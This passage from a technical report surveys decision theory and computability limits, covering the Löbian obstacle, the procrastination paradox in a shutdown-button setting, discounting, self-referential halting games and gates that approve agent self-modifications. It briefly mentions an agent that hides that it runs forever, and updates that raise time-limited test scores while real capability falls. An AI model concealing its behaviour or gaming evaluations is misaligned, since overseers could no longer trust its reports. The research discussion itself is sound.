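An agent that uses plain ZFC can't take the third step. It finds no proof that waiting is as good as pressing, falls back on its default, and presses the button at once. But the same limitation prevents it from approving changes that are obviously safe. If it considers replacing itself with a version that also acts only on proofs in ZFC, it can't prove that whatever the new version proves will be true. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that removing the obstacle could bring the paradox back.

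In an original version for the latest-halting game, an agent searches at each step for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will halt even if it waits. If it finds one, it waits and starts again from the same state. Otherwise it halts. Because the state never changes, the agent either halts after its first search or never halts. If its proof system is never wrong about halting, no such proof exists, so the agent halts after the first search. If the system can prove that its own proofs are correct, then for large enough k the agent waits forever and earns 0. Both do worse than the agent that ran other programs until they halted. Those programs had proofs of halting that didn't depend on what the agent would decide later.

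Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. The first uses a series of systems. T₀ is ZFC, and each later system adds the axiom that the one before it proves only truths. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on, but after seven such changes the agent is left with ZFC. In the button problem, this means the agent can put off pressing seven times. A programmer who wants a longer delay has to start from a higher number, and so faces the same choice as a player in the number-choosing game.

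The second solution is an endless series of sound systems, each of which trusts the next on statements of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to t", where a program can check each case. An agent can then approve changes indefinitely and trust its successors to meet goals such as never causing a disaster. The result doesn't cover the claim "this agent will eventually halt", which states that something happens at some unspecified time, so it gives the agent no reason to assume that a successor will stop. (The application to halting is original.)

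Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle with a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, it runs into almost the same paradox.

### Charging for computing time

Another remedy is to reduce the value of the latest-halting game's payment by a fraction δ at each step, so that an agent halting after t steps receives t × (1 − δ)ᵗ. (This application is original.) For δ = 0.01, the best agents halt after 99 or 100 steps and receive about 36.6. For δ = 0.001, they halt after 999 or 1,000 steps and receive about 368. A best time to halt now exists because there is no longer a jump between the payments for halting ever later and the payment for never halting. As t grows, the payment for halting approaches 0, which is also what an agent that never halts receives.

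In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) study games between two players who each submit a program that can toss coins. As in Fortnow's 2008 model, each step a program takes reduces its player's payoff by a fixed fraction, and a program that never halts earns 0. In the 2009 model, this fraction can differ between players, and Fortnow and Santhanam link it to the speed of a player's computer. If a payoff halves every second and the computer carries out a million operations a second, the fraction lost per step is about one in a million.

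The main example of a badly behaved contest is the Largest Integer game. Two players each name an integer, and the player with the larger number wins 100. If the numbers are equal, each player gets 50. Without discounting, the game has no Nash equilibrium, since at least one player can always gain by naming a larger number. It doesn't even have an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than some small amount by switching.

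Fortnow and Santhanam prove three general results for games with discounting. Two of them use a uniform equilibrium, which is a pair of programs for which any gain from switching to another fixed program disappears as both discount rates approach 0. In a strong uniform equilibrium, the gain also disappears for switches to programs that depend on the discount rates.

- If each player has finitely many actions, every Nash equilibrium of the original game corresponds to a strong uniform equilibrium with the same payoffs in the limit.
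- If the players have an endless list of actions but payoffs are bounded, then for any discount rates ε and δ above 0 there is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε + δ.
- If the payoffs are also computable, there is a uniform equilibrium.

The proof of the second result relies on discounting, which makes the payoff remaining after enough steps so small that a player loses almost nothing by ignoring longer runs. A large enough program can store what any other program does in its first steps, so only programs up to a certain size matter. There are finitely many of these, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium among them.

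The Largest Integer game has a strong uniform equilibrium, but in every uniform equilibrium of the game both players receive 0 in the limit. They spend so long producing large numbers that the prize has lost its value by the time they finish. The outcome can differ if one player's computer is always much faster. For example, if player 2's discount rate is below the square of player 1's, there are equilibria in which player 2 wins.

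Discounting may not produce an approximate equilibrium if payoffs are unbounded. There is none, for example, when a player who names the integer i receives 2ⁱ. The doubling box fails in the same way, because doubling outweighs a small daily discount. The number-choosing game also fails if we discount for each digit. (These two comparisons are original.) With a 1% discount per digit, an extra digit multiplies the number by about ten and its discounted value by about 9.9, so a longer number is always better. The latest-halting game's payoffs are also unbounded, but each extra step adds only 1, so any fixed discount eventually outweighs the gain from waiting.

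## Whether one agent can do well in every such game

No agent does best in the latest-halting game, because the game's payments have no maximum. A game that pays either 10 or 0 always has a best behaviour, but no agent finds it in every such game. For any agent, there is a game of this kind that the agent loses and a constant agent wins.

### A game against each agent

Let P be any agent. In the game against P, a player receives 10 if it halts and P doesn't, or if P halts and it doesn't, when each plays this same game. Otherwise it receives 0. This is a fixed opposite game, so its description quotes P's code and refers to P no matter who is playing. The description must also refer to itself, which is possible by the same trick that gives a program its own text.

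| What P does in the game against P | P receives | "Always halt" receives | "Always run on" receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Runs on | 0 | 10 | 0 |

P does one or the other, so P receives 0 and one of the two constant agents receives 10. (This proof and the later results about halting games in this section are original derivations.) A programmer who knows what P does here could add an exception that makes it do the opposite, but that would produce a new agent, which loses the game about itself.

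*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) applies a similar construction to decision theories. A player may take one of two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The transparent box holds 1,000. The opaque box is empty if a given decision theory, XDT, permits taking it, and otherwise holds 2,000. The player knows this rule.

- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get 1,000, while someone who takes the opaque box gets 2,000.
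- If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while someone who takes the transparent box gets 1,000.
- If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, so someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as XDT's followers and may do better.

Adding an exception for this problem to XDT produces a new theory, and the same recipe yields a problem for that theory too.

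### Winning agents that no method can find

The table proves that one of the two constant agents, both very short programs, wins, but it doesn't show which. For many choices of P, reading the code is enough to tell. But if P ignores the game and runs the six-state machine Antihydra, nobody knows which agent wins, because it is still unknown whether Antihydra halts.

No program can identify the winning constant agent for every P. Given any program Q and input x, we can write an agent that ignores its game and runs Q on x. In the game against that agent, "always run on" wins if Q halts on x, and "always halt" wins if Q runs forever. So a program that identified the winner for every P would solve the halting problem.

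Still, for each P, either a program that just prints "always halt" or one that just prints "always run on" gives the right answer. But no single program can be right about every P.

A more elaborate agent can't win all but finitely many of these games either. Suppose that an agent W won the game against every agent outside some finite list. For any Q and x, we can write an agent that ignores its game and runs Q on x, adding comments to its text if needed to keep it off the list. W would win the game against that agent, so running the two side by side would show whether Q halts on x, as in the proof that no agent wins the opposite game against every companion. Every agent therefore loses infinitely many of these games, although for each game there is a constant agent that wins it.

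*On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (Klimenko and Klimenko, 2020) studies contests between two learning algorithms. Each algorithm reads the other's source code, then prints a program to play a game such as rock-paper-scissors, in which every strategy loses to some other. An algorithm wins if its program beats the opponent's, or if it finishes and demonstrates that the opponent never will. No algorithm beats every opponent, because an opponent can run it, see which program it prints, and print one that beats that program.

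No algorithm can defeat every opponent, and this gives another proof of Turing's theorem that there is no halting tester. With a halting tester, an algorithm could check whether its opponent halts. If the opponent never halts, the algorithm could present the tester's computation as proof and claim the win. If the opponent does halt, the algorithm could run it and print a program that beats the result. The algorithm would then defeat every opponent, which is a contradiction.

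Klimenko and Klimenko extend the limit to games in which one strategy beats all others. An opponent can avoid defeat by starting a computation that never halts, provided that the algorithm can't prove that it never halts. They suggest that a weaker side might deliberately run forever and hide that it is doing so. An agent in a halting game doesn't need to hide this, because the rules assign a payoff to running forever whether or not anyone can prove that it will.

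### Whether such games are fair tests

The losing agent's programmer might complain that the game was rigged, and some games are. If a game gives 10 to every agent except P, whatever they do, P's loss doesn't reflect how well it plays.

Supporters of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to functional decision theory, wanted to set such games aside. They proposed that a game is fair if the payment depends only on what the agent does and what others predict it will do, regardless of how the agent decides. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor fills the closed box for every agent it expects to take only that box.

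Critics responded with "problematic problems" that seem to meet the standard but still put timeless agents at a disadvantage. A timeless agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. In one problem, a predictor simulates a timeless agent facing the problem, and fills the closed box with 1,000,000 if the simulated agent takes only that box. A timeless agent reasons that its choice will match the simulation's, so it takes only the closed box and gets 1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the box is full and take both boxes for 1,001,000.

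In another problem, a predictor simulates a timeless agent many times and puts 1,000,000 into whichever of ten boxes that agent is least likely to take. If there is a tie, the money goes into the tied box with the lowest number. A timeless agent can do no better than choose uniformly at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. All ten boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take it.

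In both problems the payment depends only on which boxes the player takes, but the boxes' contents depend on a simulation of one particular theory. Anyone could write the same problem about a different theory, and timeless agents would then be among the winners.

The game against P passes the proposed test just as easily. P's run has a definite outcome, so the payments are either 10 for halting and 0 for running on, or the reverse. All players that halt receive the same amount, as do all players that run on. P loses because the game's description defines the payments by P's own response to that description. P might well win if the description simply stated the same payments.

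So a test based only on the payments cannot exclude the game against P without also excluding the simplest halting games. A test based on the games' descriptions could reject any that quote the player's code. But a designer could instead quote a rewritten version of P that behaves the same way, and no program can recognise every such version.

Randomness helps only partly. *Identity and quining in UDT* suggests that some theory might be optimal for all problems in which only decisions matter, even though none is optimal for every problem. It tests this on a problem in which a predictor simulates XDT and penalises any player that makes the same decision as the simulation. A theory that always makes the same choice loses, but one that chooses evenly at random, using bits the predictor can't see, does as well as possible.

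The same holds in the game against P if P's run as companion uses fresh random bits. If P halts with probability one half, every player wins half the time and earns 5 on average. But this strategy fails in a version based on the ten-box problem, where halting wins if P halts with probability one half or less, and running on wins otherwise. P then earns at most 5 on average, whatever its probability of halting, while one of the constant agents earns 10 for certain.

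Skalse gives several reasons not to dismiss the two-box problem as unfair. It has a winning choice. Someone can set it up without knowing which theory the player follows. Every player faces the same boxes with the same contents, whereas in Newcomb's problem a causal decision theorist can say that the predictor offered more money to players who take one box.

The most promising objection Skalse considers is that followers of different theories don't face the same problem. Their situations are physically equivalent if the same actions have the same consequences, experientially equivalent if the players observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if they assign the same probability to every proposition. A follower of XDT and a follower of another theory match in the first two ways, but if they know which theories they follow, they expect different things to happen when they take the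 opaque box. Requiring epistemic equivalence would rule out this comparison, but also many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where players who can predict themselves can infer what the closed box contains.

The objection has some force in the game against P. P can discover that its companion is its own run, whereas other players face a separate program. P could not win however it reasoned, so its loss is poor evidence that it reasons badly. But the loss still matters to a programmer who has to enter an agent in this game, because one of the constant agents would earn 10 more.

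### When the copy appears by chance

Nobody designs the game in the *Lucky Omega Problem* to defeat a particular player. A programmer submits a program to Omega, who accepts only programs of at most 10¹⁰⁰ commands and stops them after 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Omega then picks another program, X, at random. The submitted program learns whether X's code is identical to its own, while X always receives the message "YES", whether or not this is true. The two programs then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The programmer's payoffs, which follow from the differences in utility given in the *Lucky Omega Problem*, are:

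| | X cooperates | X doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Submitted program cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Submitted program doesn't** | 3 | 1 |

The programmer submits an all-purpose agent written to maximise the programmer's payoff, and by an enormous coincidence it receives "YES". Several ways of reasoning lead it to cooperate. X always receives "YES" and a submitted program almost never does, so the agent is probably X. Cooperating gains the programmer 2 if the agent is X and loses the programmer only 1 if it is the submitted program. Functional decision theory gives the same answer because it treats the agent as a function that certainly controls X and may also control the submitted program.

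Under updateless decision theory, the agent should not cooperate, because the best program to submit is one that never cooperates. X's behaviour doesn't depend on what the programmer submits, and whatever X does, the programmer gets 1 more if the submitted program doesn't cooperate. Even under the approaches that say the agent should cooperate, the programmer should have submitted the program that never cooperates.

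A commenter traces the disagreement to comparing agents over two different sets of cases. When the codes match, the programmer does best with an agent that cooperates, since both copies then cooperate and the payoff is 2 instead of 1. Across all the programs that Omega might pick, the programmer does best with an agent that never cooperates. The commenter thinks an agent could reasonably act on either comparison, but leans towards the first.

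The *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, an earlier version, contains the same conflict. It advises a programmer to write a program that always takes both boxes, but describes it as counterintuitive that the running program should do so. When programs are compared by their earnings, the relevant question is which program the programmer should write. The answer shows that a constant agent can earn more than a reasoning agent even when the game's rules mention neither.

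### A halting question for each reasoner

A reasoner might have to answer a question about halting instead of choosing whether to halt. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, constructs such a question for each reasoner without assuming that the reasoner is reliable or even consistent. A reasoner can be anything that takes coded questions and gives coded answers, and only its first answer to each question counts. Charlesworth proves that either no program can reproduce the reasoner's answers, or the reasoner can't correctly answer whether a particular program halts. That program is a variant of one that simulates the reasoner.

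As reconstructed here, a suitable variant obtains the question about itself, simulates the reasoner's response and does the opposite of what the reasoner predicts, like the program that defeats a halting tester. If the reasoner never answers, the simulation never ends, so the variant runs forever and the reasoner has failed to give the correct answer.

The question has to give a choice between two opposite statements. If it gave only one, a reasoner that called every statement true would be right whenever that statement was true. The question also seems fair, because its correct answer is the same for every reasoner, and another reasoner may be able to give it.

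Charlesworth concludes that no person, group or machine can fully comprehend its own inputs and outputs. This relies on a very strict notion of comprehension, under which a single unanswerable question counts as failure. He notes that the theorem also applies to a rock, since a rock never answers anything. The theorem therefore can't help us tell good reasoners from bad ones.

### Winning a stated class of games

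If no agent can win every winnable game, a programmer can instead specify a class of games that an agent should win. The matching games against separate companions are one such class, since a single agent wins them all.

A time limit produces another such class, the games against agents that either halt within a million steps or never halt. One agent wins all of these games by running the named agent for a million steps, then running forever if that agent has halted and halting if it has not. This agent still loses the game against itself, but that game is outside the class because the agent takes more than a million steps to halt. A programmer can raise the limit and write a new agent for it, but each new agent takes longer than the limit it was written for.

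This standard is useful only if the programmer knows which games the agent will face. It also doesn't help an agent learn from its payments, which matters if the agent plays many games.

### Learning over a long sequence of games

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for agents that face an endless sequence of decisions. In round t, the agent picks one of finitely many options, estimates its reward as eₜ, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

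The standard compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The agent has to meet two conditions:

1. **No overestimation.** For every ε above 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds is at most ε once T is large enough.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have reason to distrust it. The agent tests the hypothesis by taking the options it recommends in some rounds. The sum of rₜ − hₜ over these tests must fall without limit, as measured at the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate.

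The agent can therefore ignore an attractive promise only if following that hypothesis keeps turning out worse than promised.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both conditions by holding an auction among hypotheses. The highest bidder sets the agent's choice and estimate, pays the reward it promised, and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis can bid only what it has, so one that repeatedly overestimates its reward runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances so that it can bid again. The total allowance per round approaches 0, but the sum each hypothesis receives grows without limit over time.

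The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Under mild assumptions, no agent that runs within the hypotheses' time limit can succeed on all of them. As with the million-step agent, succeeding on every program in a class takes more computation than those programs are allowed.

In one of their examples, the payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. A safe option pays 1/2. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this decision, takes the safe option, and 0 if it takes the risky one. An agent that knew everything and always chose the better option would know what it was about to do, and would then do the opposite, which is a contradiction. This is Skalse's problem with the amounts divided by 2,000 and the player in place of the named theory. (The comparison is original.)

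An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the safe option in nearly every round:

1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. Whenever the agent tests it, it pays exactly what it promised, so its record never falls.
2. By coverage, it can promise more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2.
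3. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least 1/2 in the limit.
4. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes it must approach 0.

If the set also contains a hypothesis that promises 1 for the risky option, the agent has to keep testing it forever, but ever more rarely. (This consequence is original.)

A more common standard for learning agents is low regret, where regret is the average amount by which the best single option would have beaten the agent's choices. An agent without independent random bits cannot meet this standard here, as a calculation made for this report shows. Suppose the agent takes the safe option in a fraction p of rounds and earns p/2 on average. Always taking the safe option would have earned 1/2. If we keep each round's payoffs as they were, always taking the risky option would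 have earned p. The agent's regret is therefore the larger of 1/2 and p, minus p/2, and is never below 1/4. It is smallest at p = 1/2, where the agent earns only 1/4, half of what the safe option guarantees.

Regret can approach 0 if the agent has a source of random noise independent of the decisions it faces. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise, particularly since minimising regret can mean giving up actual rewards.

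This standard doesn't conflict with the theorem that every agent loses a winnable game. If each round's problem referred to the learner, another agent could take the risky option every time and earn nearly 1 on average, twice as much as the learner. But the learner would earn 0 if it copied that agent, because copying would change the risky option's reward. The standard compares the learner only with advice it could follow, so it doesn't require the learner to match the other agent's earnings.

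The standard is otherwise quite weak. It applies only in the limit, so an agent can play badly for any finite number of rounds. The agent also makes each choice only for the current round's reward. Finally, the standard allows many outcomes. Two such learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might settle on cooperating nearly always or only occasionally.

Halting games also need a time limit for this standard to apply, because an agent that runs forever never reaches the next round. If the agent chooses between halting within T steps and running for longer, every round ends and the agent can learn from its reward.

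### Programs that approve changes to agents

A programmer could also try to improve an agent by replacing it whenever a better one is found. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a program, which they call a gate, can decide which replacements to approve. The gate receives the current agent and a candidate, and always finishes with "approve" or "reject". In their main example, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

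No gate can approve every improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, and a candidate obtains its own code and runs the gate on itself. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate approves it, so it is no improvement, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it, in which case it would have been an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. They extend the result to a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is any. Even if the gate can read the code that generates the list, it fails when the first proposal outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of the current agent. Random choices don't help a gate that must be right at least two thirds of the time about every candidate, because a program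 without randomness could check all the possible coin tosses and give the more probable answer, which would always be correct.

These failures resemble the game against P. Every gate misjudges some candidate that a constant gate would judge correctly, since "reject everything" correctly rejects a bad candidate and "approve everything" correctly approves a good one. (The comparison is this report's own.) The theorem doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gates, as Moser and colleagues stress. A gate that approves only candidates with a sound proof of improvement never approves a bad one, but it fails to approve infinitely many good ones.

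A time limit makes an exact gate possible. If a program scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within T steps, the gate can check each of finitely many candidates by running it for T steps. The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem, because running the gate would take it past the limit.

However, winning more games within a time limit doesn't guarantee progress in games without one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the time-limited score but lower the score without a limit. In an example with ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to score on any. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, the time-limited score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Testing with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but it is an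 open question how quickly such losses can grow when whatever supplies the updates adapts to the testing schedule.
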